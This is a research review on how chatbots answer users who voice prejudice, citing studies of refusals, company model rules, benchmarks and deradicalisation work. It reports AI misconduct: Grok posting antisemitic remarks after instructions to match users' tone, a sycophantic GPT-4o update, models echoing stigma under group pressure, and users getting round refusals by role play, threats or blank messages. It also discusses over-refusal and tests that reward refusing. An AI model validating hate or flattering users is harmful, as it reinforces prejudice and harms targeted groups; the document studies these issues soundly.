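Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 Americans requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on the motive. In some, for example, a humorist compiling a book asked for classic jokes, and in others, the user wanted the same jokes to turn them against particular groups. Each person rated eight replies, including a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information instead, partial help and full help.

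People liked full help best and a flat refusal least. Replies that gave a reason and replies that offered related information fell in between, with reasons slightly ahead. Partial help, which gave general information but nothing the user could act on, lowered people's opinion of the reply less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

This finding doesn't transfer well to a stated belief. Partial help works by withholding dangerous details, and the user in the running example doesn't ask for any. Zheng and colleagues also describe their partial replies as deliberately vague, with no statement that the model is refusing. The equivalent here would be a few pleasant generalities about who owns the media that don't address whether the theory is true. The user might be satisfied with that reply because they might think the chatbot agreed.

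Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference to their ratings, so even those given a harmful purpose preferred full help. But the model's response strongly predicted what they thought it should have done. This gives some support to the worry that users learn what is normal from how a chatbot behaves. However, participants were role-playing, each conversation ended after one reply, and the researchers could not check whether people stayed in character.

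#### Moral refusals

Users particularly dislike refusals on ethical grounds. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of their comparisons. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as a lack of current information, won 16 per cent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal may feel like a judgement of the user's intentions.

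The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and clearly related to the prompt. So a chatbot that declines to discuss the running example would probably annoy people less if it mentioned antisemitism than if it gave a stock refusal.

But saying more also leaves more room for moralising. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots' refusals tend to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes. Many real refusals are therefore partly condemnations, and a user's annoyance could be a reaction to the refusal or to the condemnation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes a scheme for classifying refusals by their wording, which would make it easier to study the two separately.

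#### Reasons wear thin

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether giving a reason for refusing still helps when refusals are common. They showed 599 people 18 factual questions with replies written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were true and some were false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, either with no explanation or with a short reason, such as having found conflicting information.

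When the chatbot refused only twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People were dissatisfied even when the chatbot refused only twice and gave a reason. They preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

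People also rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did, though they could have taken the refusals as a sign that its other answers were more reliable.

The questions in this study avoided politics and religion, and the refusals expressed uncertainty instead of disapproval, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens when a chatbot refuses prejudiced messages. Repetition could still matter, because a user who raises the same theory in several ways and gets the same polite reason each time may soon stop finding it comforting.

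### What people do after a refusal

Ratings don't show whether people leave. Comparing users whom a model refused with users whom it answered doesn't isolate the effect of refusal, because models refuse riskier requests, and people who make those requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem with a natural experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and grant a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did after each response approximates a randomized experiment. Kireyev used logs of conversations with 15 models, the newest released in April 2025, and counted how many users sent another message.

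The logs gave precise enough estimates for 13 combinations of model and data source. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4, the reduction shrank from 17 points with the March 2023 version to 10 points with the January 2024 version. For GPT-4.1-mini, the most recent model, the estimate was close to zero.

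The users differed too, so this may not mean that people have got used to refusals. With GPT-4o, users were 7.6 points less likely to continue after a refusal in a general sample of conversations, and 2.9 points less likely in a sample chosen for risky content. Adjusting for the content of requests also made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after Kireyev's adjustment the gap was only 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

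Most people who stayed in the conversation after a refusal kept trying to get an answer. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of those that were not blank, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent used tactics such as role play or threats to get round the refusal, compared with 6.5 per cent of messages from people who had received an answer. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41 per cent of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, often with the content it had just refused to produce.

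The Alexa users had done much the same, staying on the subject after a plain refusal. But a person who has stated a belief has no request to repeat. After "I'm not able to discuss that", they might restate the theory, demand to know why the chatbot won't discuss it, or treat the refusal as further proof.

Kireyev points out that the method works for any feature of a reply that varies by chance when the prompt stays the same. If a model sometimes refuses to discuss a hateful claim and sometimes rebuts it, researchers could use existing logs to compare the two replies and see which keeps people talking and what they say next, but not what they believe.

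### Whether refused users go elsewhere

Refusal looks much worse if it sends people to a chatbot that agrees with them. Kireyev's figures don't show whether it does, because they record only whether someone sent another message in the same conversation. A user who stopped may have gone to another service, come back the next day or stopped for an unrelated reason.

People can give up on a chatbot quickly. Kireyev cites a study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45 per cent of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress. But bank customers can phone the bank instead, and their frustration had nothing to do with moral disapproval.

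More direct evidence comes from *User preferences for large language model refusals*, in which Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model which systems people would choose if they expected some to refuse. Closed models gave better answers but refused more often than open-source models, which anyone can download. This allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules, closed models could gain market share.

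These are predictions based on people's votes between pairs of answers shown on a website. Switching to another system takes more effort than voting, because users have to find one and perhaps install it and accept worse answers. The votes also covered risky prompts in general, and someone who wants forbidden instructions has a stronger reason to look for another system than someone who has made an antisemitic remark.

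A determined user could find a more permissive model. When the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) tested how well open-source models resist producing antisemitic and dangerous content, scores ranged from 57 out of 100 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The test did not measure how many people switch models after a refusal.

Social media bans are an imperfect comparison. A banned user loses an account and an audience and has to go elsewhere to keep posting, whereas a user refused by a chatbot keeps the account and can still use it for recipes and homework. Refused users are therefore probably less likely to leave entirely, but they can easily keep one chatbot for work and use another for conspiracy theories, and a count of lost customers wouldn't include them.

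Rebuttal can drive people away too. In the GPT-3 study, climate sceptics were more likely than other participants to get links to outside sources, but they were 0.6 points less willing to continue. Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that agree with them and see those chatbots as unbiased. The risk of losing the user therefore counts against refusal only if refusal drives away more people than rebuttal does. To compare the two, researchers would have to randomly assign people to refusal or rebuttal and follow them across all the chatbots they use, for instance by paying volunteers to share their chat histories from several services.

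## Company rules and tests of deployed chatbots

When a user voices a prejudice, whether the chatbot refuses to engage, rebukes them or argues with them depends mainly on the company behind it. Several companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and outside groups have tested how the products behave in practice.

### OpenAI's rules on hate and extremism

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a long set of instructions to OpenAI's models, illustrated with good and bad replies. Each instruction has a level of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override a "root" rule. A user can switch off a "user" rule by asking, and the context of a conversation alone can override a "guideline".

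The ban on hateful content is a root rule. It covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. A model may still quote such language to criticise or explain it. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. A reply breaks the rule if it gives the same quotation and adds only that the slogan was common at the time.

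When users request hateful content, OpenAI's approved replies are mostly refusals with a redirect. A user who asks for a list of reasons to put Christians in camps gets a refusal and an offer to discuss religion's role in public life or the history of religious persecution. A user who wants more ways to taunt a gay schoolmate gets an offer of jokes that don't put anyone down. These redirects stay much closer to the subject than the questions about music in the Alexa trial. They might lead a user to think about the prejudice rather than briefly forget it, but the Alexa trial can't show whether they do.

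OpenAI has different guidance for users drawn to an extremist movement, such as one who writes, "I've been considering joining ISIS. They say they defend traditions." The model should calm the situation, discourage involvement and, where relevant, present the ideology as harmful and widely discredited, all in a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner".

OpenAI's approved reply first states that the United Nations, the European Union and many governments designate ISIS as a terrorist organisation. It then mentions the group's violence and human rights abuses, warns that supporting such organisations is illegal in many places, and suggests that the user talk to someone they trust or contact a mental health or crisis service. OpenAI contrasts this with a reply that describes the usual stages of joining, from radicalisation to travel, which this user could read as directions.

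The approved reply is closest to condemnation, with a legal warning and a referral added. None of its facts address the user's reason, which is that ISIS defends traditions. The reply doesn't mention traditions or ask what the user means by them. It avoids lecturing in that its tone is calm, but the user has probably already heard almost everything in it.

An evidence-led reply could begin with the claim about traditions, noting that in 2014 ISIS blew up the Mosul mosque traditionally believed to hold the Prophet Jonah's tomb, and that more than 120 Muslim scholars signed an open letter that year rejecting the group's reading of Islam. A question-led reply could ask which traditions the user feels are under threat. Either reply could still end with the referral.

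The experiments on milder cases give some reason to prefer these alternatives. Telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory had less than a third of the effect of arguing with them, and warning Twitter users about the consequences of racist posts had no consistent effect. But unlike this user, none of those participants was thinking of joining an armed group. A successful referral could matter more for this user than any change of belief.

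In a second example, OpenAI ranks a bare refusal above assistance but below a reply that responds to what the person has said. A user writes, "I want to shoot someone." The approved reply suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" counts as a minor fault, and asking whether the user already has a gun or wants advice on getting one is a violation.

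### Informing without persuading

The user in the running example has not asked for hateful content or mentioned violence, so the instructions on objectivity are the most relevant. OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence and to avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view. The models may explain that a theory has no factual support, but they should not offer "blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user".

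These instructions rule out validating the running example or merely condemning it. They also count against refusal, because under the guideline "No topic is off limits", models should never avoid a subject just because it is sensitive. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself a way of pushing an agenda. That leaves presenting the evidence without trying to change the user's mind. The model may try to persuade the user if asked, as in "Taxes are bad. Change my mind."

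The ban on unrequested persuasion probably gives up little of the benefit of debunking, because in *Just the Facts* a chatbot told only to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them. The greater risk is that a model will follow the rule by replying with a single sentence, such as "There is no evidence for that." This reply would be objective and accurate, but it would ignore the existence of Jewish film executives, which led the user to the theory.

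OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't want its models to act on their own idea of what benefits humanity. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company accepts that a model may therefore stay neutral on subjects where some people see a clear wrong. It makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so a model asked whether genocide is justified should say that genocide is wrong.

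Informing people without an agenda can still conflict with discouraging them from extremism. The rule on extremism takes precedence because it is a root rule, while the one on objectivity is only a user rule. But the model first has to decide whether the user shows signs of vulnerability to radicalisation. The running example is borderline because violent movements have often relied on the theory that Jews control governments, but most people who believe it never join one. If the user added "and somebody has to do something about it", the case for actively discouraging them would be much stronger.

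The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, already contained this tension. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces its list of default behaviours, where an instruction to "discourage hate" comes directly before "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example from that version, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The approved reply states the scientific consensus, then adds that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade anyone. By October 2025, OpenAI was listing almost the same words as a violation when the user had asked the model to change their mind.

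### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Objectivity remains the default for OpenAI's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model may argue from one viewpoint if a user or developer explicitly requests it, but should not assume that they want this just because it expects the answer to please them. This rule against validation matters more now because the revised Model Spec also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to infer what people want. For example, a user who has made hostile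 remarks about Jews for months has not, by doing so, asked the chatbot to agree with those remarks.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice. The most basic prohibitions, including those on helping with terrorism or persecution, are unchanged. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it had classed as matters of style. Curiosity seems to be more than a matter of style when a user voices a prejudice, because it gives the model a reason to ask what is behind the remark.

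One new passage comes close to describing how a chatbot might handle such a user. The model should consider how people might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these things when appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the running example, this would support offering evidence and asking what would count against the theory, but not quietly steering the user towards tolerance on the assumption that they would be grateful later.

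Chatbots do not always follow their developers' rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which presents a way to check models against their developers' published rules, had already noted that significant gaps remained despite the companies' promises. One of its examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's rules already told models not to be sycophantic, but the update made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

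### Other companies' rules

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. The two approaches lead to similar behaviour on prejudice. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to state clear facts plainly even when they are unwelcome, keep its opinions on contested political questions to itself by default, and not moralise at people who haven't asked for ethical advice.

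Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on persuasion. Anthropic allows Claude to influence people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. If the user in the running example read the evidence and replied, "I still think there's something in it," OpenAI's default would give the model little reason to press the point, because it has already informed the user. Anthropic's rules leave more room for another argument, as long as it is honest.

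Google and Meta have published less about how a model should answer a prejudiced remark. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app bar replies that encourage discrimination or describe protected groups as inferior. Meta's public policy for its Llama models forbids people to use them for harassment or discrimination. A chatbot could refuse to respond to the remark, condemn it or rebut it without breaking either company's rules.

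Reuters obtained a copy of Meta's internal chatbot standards and reported on them in August 2025. The standards banned hate speech in general but let the company's chatbot write statements demeaning people for protected characteristics. One example they listed as acceptable was a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. A user who already believed this could have taken the paragraph as confirmation.

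xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Publishing it lets outsiders see exactly what the company told the model, but a company can also rewrite a prompt in minutes, without retraining or much testing.

### From agreeable bots to Grok

Early chatbots often agreed with offensive remarks because they had learned from people who did. Microsoft launched a bot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users taught it to repeat racist and antisemitic statements. In *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues found that people agreed in 42 per cent of their replies to toxic Reddit comments, but in only 13 per cent of their replies to harmless ones. People who disagree with a toxic comment may usually ignore it, which would leave mostly sympathetic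 replies for a model to imitate. DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, was about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

Later training made open agreement of this kind much rarer in leading chatbots, but Grok's posts in July 2025 showed that it could easily return. Users on X can bring Grok into a public discussion by mentioning its account. On 8 July, it began posting antisemitic remarks. It suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people, called itself "MechaHitler", and named Adolf Hitler when a user asked which historical figure would best deal with this supposed problem.

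xAI deleted posts and apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the code around the model that had been active for 16 hours and had restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the result was that Grok echoed extremist posts instead of refusing to go along with them.

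If that account is right, the instruction to match the user's tone worked as an instruction to validate the user's views. That would probably have been harmless in a conversation about football, but in reply to someone blaming Jews for a disaster, it meant joining in. The explanation comes from the company itself, but it fits the finding that chatbots which take the user's side on the facts make people's attitudes more extreme. Unlike a private conversation, the posts were visible to everyone on X, including the people they attacked, and users could share them as proof that an AI had worked out the truth for itself.

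### Conspiracy questions from a curious user

In *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia posed as a casually curious user who had heard about a conspiracy theory and wanted to know more. They asked six chat systems about nine theories. The systems included Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, Grok and two versions of ChatGPT. Five theories were old and thoroughly debunked, and four concerned events in the news at the time.

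The answers varied widely between systems and between theories. The researchers concluded that companies had built their safeguards selectively and seemed especially concerned that their products not appear racist. The chatbots also pushed back more firmly on theories about national traumas such as the 9/11 attacks. They were less strict with other theories, and might present several versions of events as though they were equally plausible.

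Chatbots treat some conspiracy theories more strictly than others. This helps in the running example, because companies have taken care over openly antisemitic theories. But it also risks making the theories that chatbots treat more leniently look respectable by comparison. Many conspiracy theories also lead to antisemitism in stages. Someone can start by asking who really killed President Kennedy, get a tolerant answer, and several messages later arrive at the idea of a secret group that controls governments.

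The study relied on judging the chatbots' answers, and the researchers asked questions instead of stating beliefs. It therefore shows what a curious person might have read in late 2024, but not how the same chatbots would have answered someone who already held those beliefs.

### The ADL AI Index

The largest published test of how chatbots respond to antisemitism is the AI Index in ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, and human and AI evaluators assessed the replies. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

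The chats covered 37 topics in three categories. The "anti-Jewish" category contains traditional claims such as Holocaust denial, the "anti-Zionist" category contains claims about Zionism and its supporters, and the "extremist" category contains narratives from extremist movements across the political spectrum. For these topics, the researchers asked survey questions, gave open-ended prompts, held multi-step conversations, requested document summaries and asked the models to interpret images.

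Models generally did best on traditional claims about Jews, including the claim that Jews control the media. The running example is therefore close to the easiest case for a deployed chatbot. Models struggled most with extremist material.

Performance also varied by type of interaction, with models doing best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. In their summaries, some models argued for the theory that Jews control the financial system without including any counterargument or indicating that the theory was harmful. In other chats, the researchers got models to write scripts for YouTube personas, one of which described "Jewish-controlled central banks" as the "puppet masters" behind every major economic collapse. A model that rejects a theory when asked about it can still promote it in a writing task.

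ADL's test and OpenAI's rules also conflict over document summaries. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to comply with limited requests to summarise, translate or analyse material the user has supplied, even if the models would not be allowed to produce it themselves, because the user already has it. A faithful summary of an antisemitic pamphlet contains antisemitic arguments, so a model could follow OpenAI's rule and fail ADL's test. The model often can't tell whether the user is a historian, who would probably want the plain summary, or a teenager who has just found the pamphlet online and would benefit from a sentence on where its claims came from.

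The "anti-Zionist" category is the most disputed part of the index. ADL regards much hostility to Zionism as antisemitism. But the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (2021), a statement by a group of scholars, argues that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic in itself, though it can be in particular cases. When a user's statement is antisemitic by ADL's standard but not by the declaration's, a chatbot that describes both sides would be following the usual company rule for contested political questions, yet ADL could count that answer as a failure to challenge bias.

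The dispute can greatly affect an overall score. Suppose a model scores 90 on the anti-Jewish category, 30 on the anti-Zionist one and 60 on the extremist one. Its overall score is 60 if the three count equally and 75 if the disputed anti-Zionist category is left out. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot would answer the running example should look at the anti-Jewish score rather than either average.

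Small differences between models, such as DeepSeek's one-point lead over Gemini, could easily be chance. An even split of 25,000 chats would have given each model about 4,200, or about 113 per topic and 23 for each combination of topic and interaction type. Claude's 23-point lead over ChatGPT is unlikely to be chance, although it could partly reflect a style of answering that the evaluators preferred.

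The scores are also out of date because the companies have replaced the models that ADL tested. ADL warns that the same test could give different results later. The index is now more useful for showing which kinds of request chatbots handle poorly than for choosing a chatbot.

### How the scoring rule decides the winner

Anyone designing a test of how chatbots reply to prejudice has to decide what a good reply is. The refusal "I'm not able to discuss that" in response to the running example would score 100 points under one invented rule and 0 under another. The first rule gives 100 points for declining, 50 for discussing the claim without supporting it, and 0 for supporting it. The second gives 100 points for explaining why the claim is false, 50 for calling it false or hateful without explaining why, and 0 for anything else.

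| Reply to the running example | Rule that rewards declining | Rule that rewards rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 0 |
| Condemnation | 50 | 50 |
| Evidence-led engagement | 50 | 100 |
| Question-led engagement | 50 | 0 |
| Validation | 0 | 0 |

The same refusal gets full marks under one rule and none under the rule that rewards rebuttal, where it scores no better than telling the user that they are right. A good question, "What would this group have to do for you to say that it controls a government?", also gets no marks because it doesn't explain anything by itself. Its value depends on the rest of the conversation, which a test of single replies doesn't measure.

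The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two chatbots. For example, given 100 hateful claims, a cautious chatbot might refuse to discuss 70, rebut 20 and validate 10, while a more talkative one rebuts 75 and validates 25. Under a rule that gives full credit for refusing and half credit for rebutting, the cautious chatbot scores 80 and the talkative one 37.5. If only rebuttals earn credit, the talkative chatbot leads by 75 to 20, even though it validates two and a half times as many hateful claims.

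A company most needs to know how often the chatbot agreed, refused or argued, which the breakdown shows and neither average does. The reader can then decide how bad each response is. OpenAI's example of the user who wants to shoot someone implies another ranking, with refusal between arguing and agreeing, which seems closer to the evidence on prejudice than either invented rule. A test shouldn't treat refusal and agreement as equally bad, because refusal leaves the belief unchanged while agreement may strengthen it.

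ADL assessed how well models identify and counter hateful claims, so its index is closer to the rule that rewards rebuttal. Claude's score is evidence that it usually challenged such claims, but ADL did not measure whether a reply would change anyone's mind. Rabb and colleagues did measure that, using an earlier version of Claude that they had told to argue. The two studies suggest that a chatbot that rebuts antisemitic claims by default can reduce belief in them, but ordinary rebuttals may be shorter and less tailored than those in the experiment.

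Scoring rules can also affect how future models behave, because developers train their models to do well on prominent tests. If a test gives credit only for declining, a developer can raise its score by making the model refuse more, including in doubtful cases such as a question about immigration and crime. A test that gives credit only for rebuttal encourages the model to argue with people who have expressed no prejudice. A good test would therefore include harmless messages that resemble prejudiced ones and deduct points when the model lectures the user.

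### Prejudice inside a polite request

Many prejudiced messages don't contain a claim to rebut. A user might ask for a tactful way to keep a colleague with depression off an important project. The request is polite and sounds practical, but it assumes the colleague can't cope.

*SDARE-BENCH* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle stigma, a negative mark that lowers people's standing and leads others to exclude them. It covers 93 types of stigma and contains 1,138 single messages and 1,388 group conversations. In the group conversations, four people exchange eight messages and then ask the model for advice or wording. GPT and Gemini models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers removed those flagged as harmful by any of five automatic filters. They also included comparison scenarios without stigma.

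The researchers gave the scenarios to eight models without any instructions about stigma. Across all single messages, 31 per cent of replies expressed stigma and 15 per cent pushed back against it. In the group conversations, 69 per cent expressed stigma and 5 per cent pushed back.

When the user expressed the stigma, 69 per cent of replies expressed it too, compared with 13 per cent when the user was its target. Fong and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation. Another is that the model simply did what the user asked. A well-worded message that keeps the colleague off the project repeats the prejudice even if the model never flatters anyone. The models rarely added stigma of their own, with only 14 replies to the comparison scenarios containing any across all eight models.

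Social pressure made replies more likely to express stigma. In group conversations that included the target of the stigma and someone defending them, about 80 per cent of replies expressed stigma. When the researchers replaced the target and the defender with two more people who agreed with the prejudice, the figure rose to 97.5 per cent. Grok was in a similar position on X, where it joined public discussions that were already hostile and had instructions to match their tone. Chatbots in group chats at work or among friends could face the same pressure.

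An automatic classifier, trained on 1,392 replies that experts had labelled, judged most of the replies. It agreed with the experts on whether stigma was present 91 per cent of the time. To check that it was not just reacting to the prejudice in the conversation, the researchers substituted a harmless reply in 100 of the one-sided group conversations. The share classed as stigmatising fell from 98 per cent to zero.

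The figures don't apply directly to the best-known chatbots, because Fong and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. They excluded the models used to build the test, and the eight they evaluated included DeepSeek-V3.1 and several small models from Mistral, Microsoft and Alibaba. The scenarios were also artificial, and group conversations differ from single messages in length and complexity as well as in the number of people.

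The contrast with simpler tests probably holds more generally. When the researchers gave the same models an older test that allows only "yes", "no" or "can't tell", just 2.4 per cent of the answers showed stigma. ADL also found that models did best on survey questions. Asking a chatbot whether it agrees with a prejudice therefore seems a poor way to predict how it will respond to a request for help that contains the prejudice.

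Judging a chatbot by a single reply can be just as misleading when the user is determined. Someone who believes the claim in the running example will often answer a rebuttal by insisting that the rivalry between media companies is staged, or that everyone they know has noticed the same thing. ADL included conversations of several steps, and *DyMT-ESB* is a test of social bias built around them. Fong and colleagues used group conversations in which people exchange eight messages but the model responds only once.

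A harder test would use a simulated believer who keeps objecting for ten or twenty turns, and would record at each turn whether the chatbot rebuts, refuses, changes the subject or agrees. It could distinguish a chatbot that holds its position from one that rebuts well at first but ends up conceding that the user may have a point.

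## Deradicalisation programmes and cases of violence

A believer who objects to every rebuttal may have a lot to lose by changing their mind. Someone in a neo-Nazi group who gave up the theory in the running example could lose their friends, partner and safety. Online experiments seldom reach such people. Rabb and colleagues recruited from a survey panel, and even there the conversations had less effect on the most prejudiced participants. Most of what researchers know about committed extremists comes from programmes that help them leave, campaigns against recruitment, and court cases.

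### How an exit programme works

Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, define disengagement as a change in behaviour, such as leaving an extremist group, and deradicalisation as the rejection of ideas that support violence. Either can happen without the other. A man might leave a neo-Nazi group because he is tired of fighting but still believe that Jews control governments. Another might stop believing this but stay for fear of what the others would do if he left. Governments first focused on disengagement, through arrests or incentives, and only later tried to change beliefs. A chatbot that rebuts the running example is attempting a small part of deradicalisation.

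The German organisation EXIT-Deutschland works on both. Bernd Wagner founded it in 2000, according to the broadcaster DW. *Ausstieg aus dem Extremismus* (Krause and Wagner, 2023), EXIT's own account of its work, describes "accepting youth work", an approach from the 1990s in which German youth workers were meant to accept young right-wing radicals as they were. In many places, a mistaken idea of acceptance had the opposite effect to the one the workers wanted. Chatbot developers who hope to imitate deep canvassing face a similar risk.

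Extremists usually contact deradicalisation programmes first. The Local describes emails and phone calls that gradually lead to meetings and counselling. One far-right activist, Benneckenstein, called EXIT after an attack on his friends, and later helped other neo-Nazis in Bavaria to leave. CBS News notes in its report on him that first contact takes trust on both sides. Violence Prevention Network, another German organisation, also treats a trusting relationship as the basic requirement in its *Dissociation and disengagement assistance*. Its staff sometimes approach people directly or meet them in prison.

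Much of the help is practical. Former comrades may threaten or blackmail people who leave, so EXIT sometimes works with the police to provide new identities. In *How To Leave the Neo-Nazis in Two Easy Lessons*, EXIT counsellor Fabian Wichmann told The Forward that the first step is to cut all ties with other neo-Nazis. The counsellor and client then discuss what the ideology meant to the client, what its goal was and what the client wants now. Some people would rather leave quietly, while others want to talk through the whole ideology.

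A chatbot could take part in that discussion at any hour, but it can't hide anyone from former comrades or replace the friends they have lost. EXIT's clients have also usually begun to doubt before they get in touch. The user in the running example may have no doubts, so a counsellor's success with people who want to leave is weak evidence of how a chatbot would do with that user.

### Why nobody knows how well these programmes work

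Lewis and colleagues looked for research on programmes that assess each person, plan support for them and follow their progress. They found 47 suitable studies of how such programmes operate, but none rigorous enough to show whether the programmes reduce extremism. Another review, *Public Mental Health Approaches to Online Radicalisation*, searched for studies of mental health programmes aimed at online extremism and found none that were eligible.

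The most obvious difficulty in evaluating exit programmes is self-selection, because the people who contact one may be those who would have left anyway. Researchers could solve this by assigning people at random, but that would mean withholding help from some who might be dangerous. Governments may also refuse to share their data. Costa (2021) reports interviews with 17 practitioners from 14 programmes in seven European countries. Such interviews can describe how the work is done but can't replace a comparison group.

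Low reoffending figures don't prove that a programme works. Suppose that 130 people join a programme, 30 drop out, and 3 of the remaining 100 return to extremism. The programme could report a rate of 3 per cent. If half of those who dropped out also returned, the rate for everyone who joined would be about 14 per cent. The figure also depends on the length of the follow-up and on whether "returning" means a conviction, renewed contact with the group or a hateful post. Even an accurate 3 per cent would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people who receive no help return to extremism.

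Practitioners agree on some things. In the studies Lewis and colleagues reviewed, support seemed to go better when staff tailored it to the client and could build trust, and worse when they focused too much on risk. These are reasonable lessons from experience, but nobody has tested them against an alternative.

### Stories against extremist stories

Counter-narratives, which are messages meant to challenge the stories that extremists use to justify violence, are easier to test in experiments. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, 12 of them randomised. Most participants were students. In most of the studies, the counter-narrative challenged a hostile portrayal of another group, such as Muslims or Palestinians, so the review is directly relevant to prejudice.

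The reviewers could combine results from eleven randomised trials. On average, counter-narratives reduced risk factors for violent radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations. The table lists attitudes to the other group separately from support for violence.

| What researchers measured | Example | Result in randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to the group | How warmly people rate it | Fell by 0.36 |
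| Seeing the group as a danger | Whether its members seem violent | Fell by 0.60 |
| Seeing the group as alien or of low standing | How much people think they have in common with it | No clear change |
| Support for violence | Support for military action in Muslim countries | No effect in the only trial |

The fall in hostility matches the average effect that Paluck and colleagues found across experiments on prejudice, and it calls for the same caution because these trials were also small. The evidence on violence is much thinner. The trial in the last row found no effect, and neither did two studies without control groups that measured agreement with extremist propaganda. Carthy and colleagues group all three under intent to act violently, but supporting a military campaign is very different from planning to hurt someone. The review therefore doesn't establish whether counter-narratives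 prevent attacks.

Two of the trials show how much results can depend on the method and the question. In one, Israeli school pupils read about Poles who had saved Jews during the Holocaust and heard from one of the rescuers, and came to see Poles as more like themselves. In the other, Americans watched film and television clips of helpful Muslim characters. They became much more willing to have contact with Muslims, such as renting a room to one, but also scored much higher on a measure of stigma. One item on that measure was whether "most people would think less of" a Muslim, so the clips may have changed what viewers thought about other people's prejudice without making the viewers more prejudiced themselves. Both effects were implausibly large, at 2.55 and 1.68 standard deviations.

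The reviewers advise against "persuasion", by which they mean techniques such as absorbing people in a story or a video game, so their advice is not a judgement on evidence-led engagement. Only one randomised trial of these persuasion techniques contributed to the combined results. One other trial, in which participants received warnings about conspiratorial propaganda and counter-arguments to it in advance, had one of the larger effects (0.57).

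#### A possible backfire

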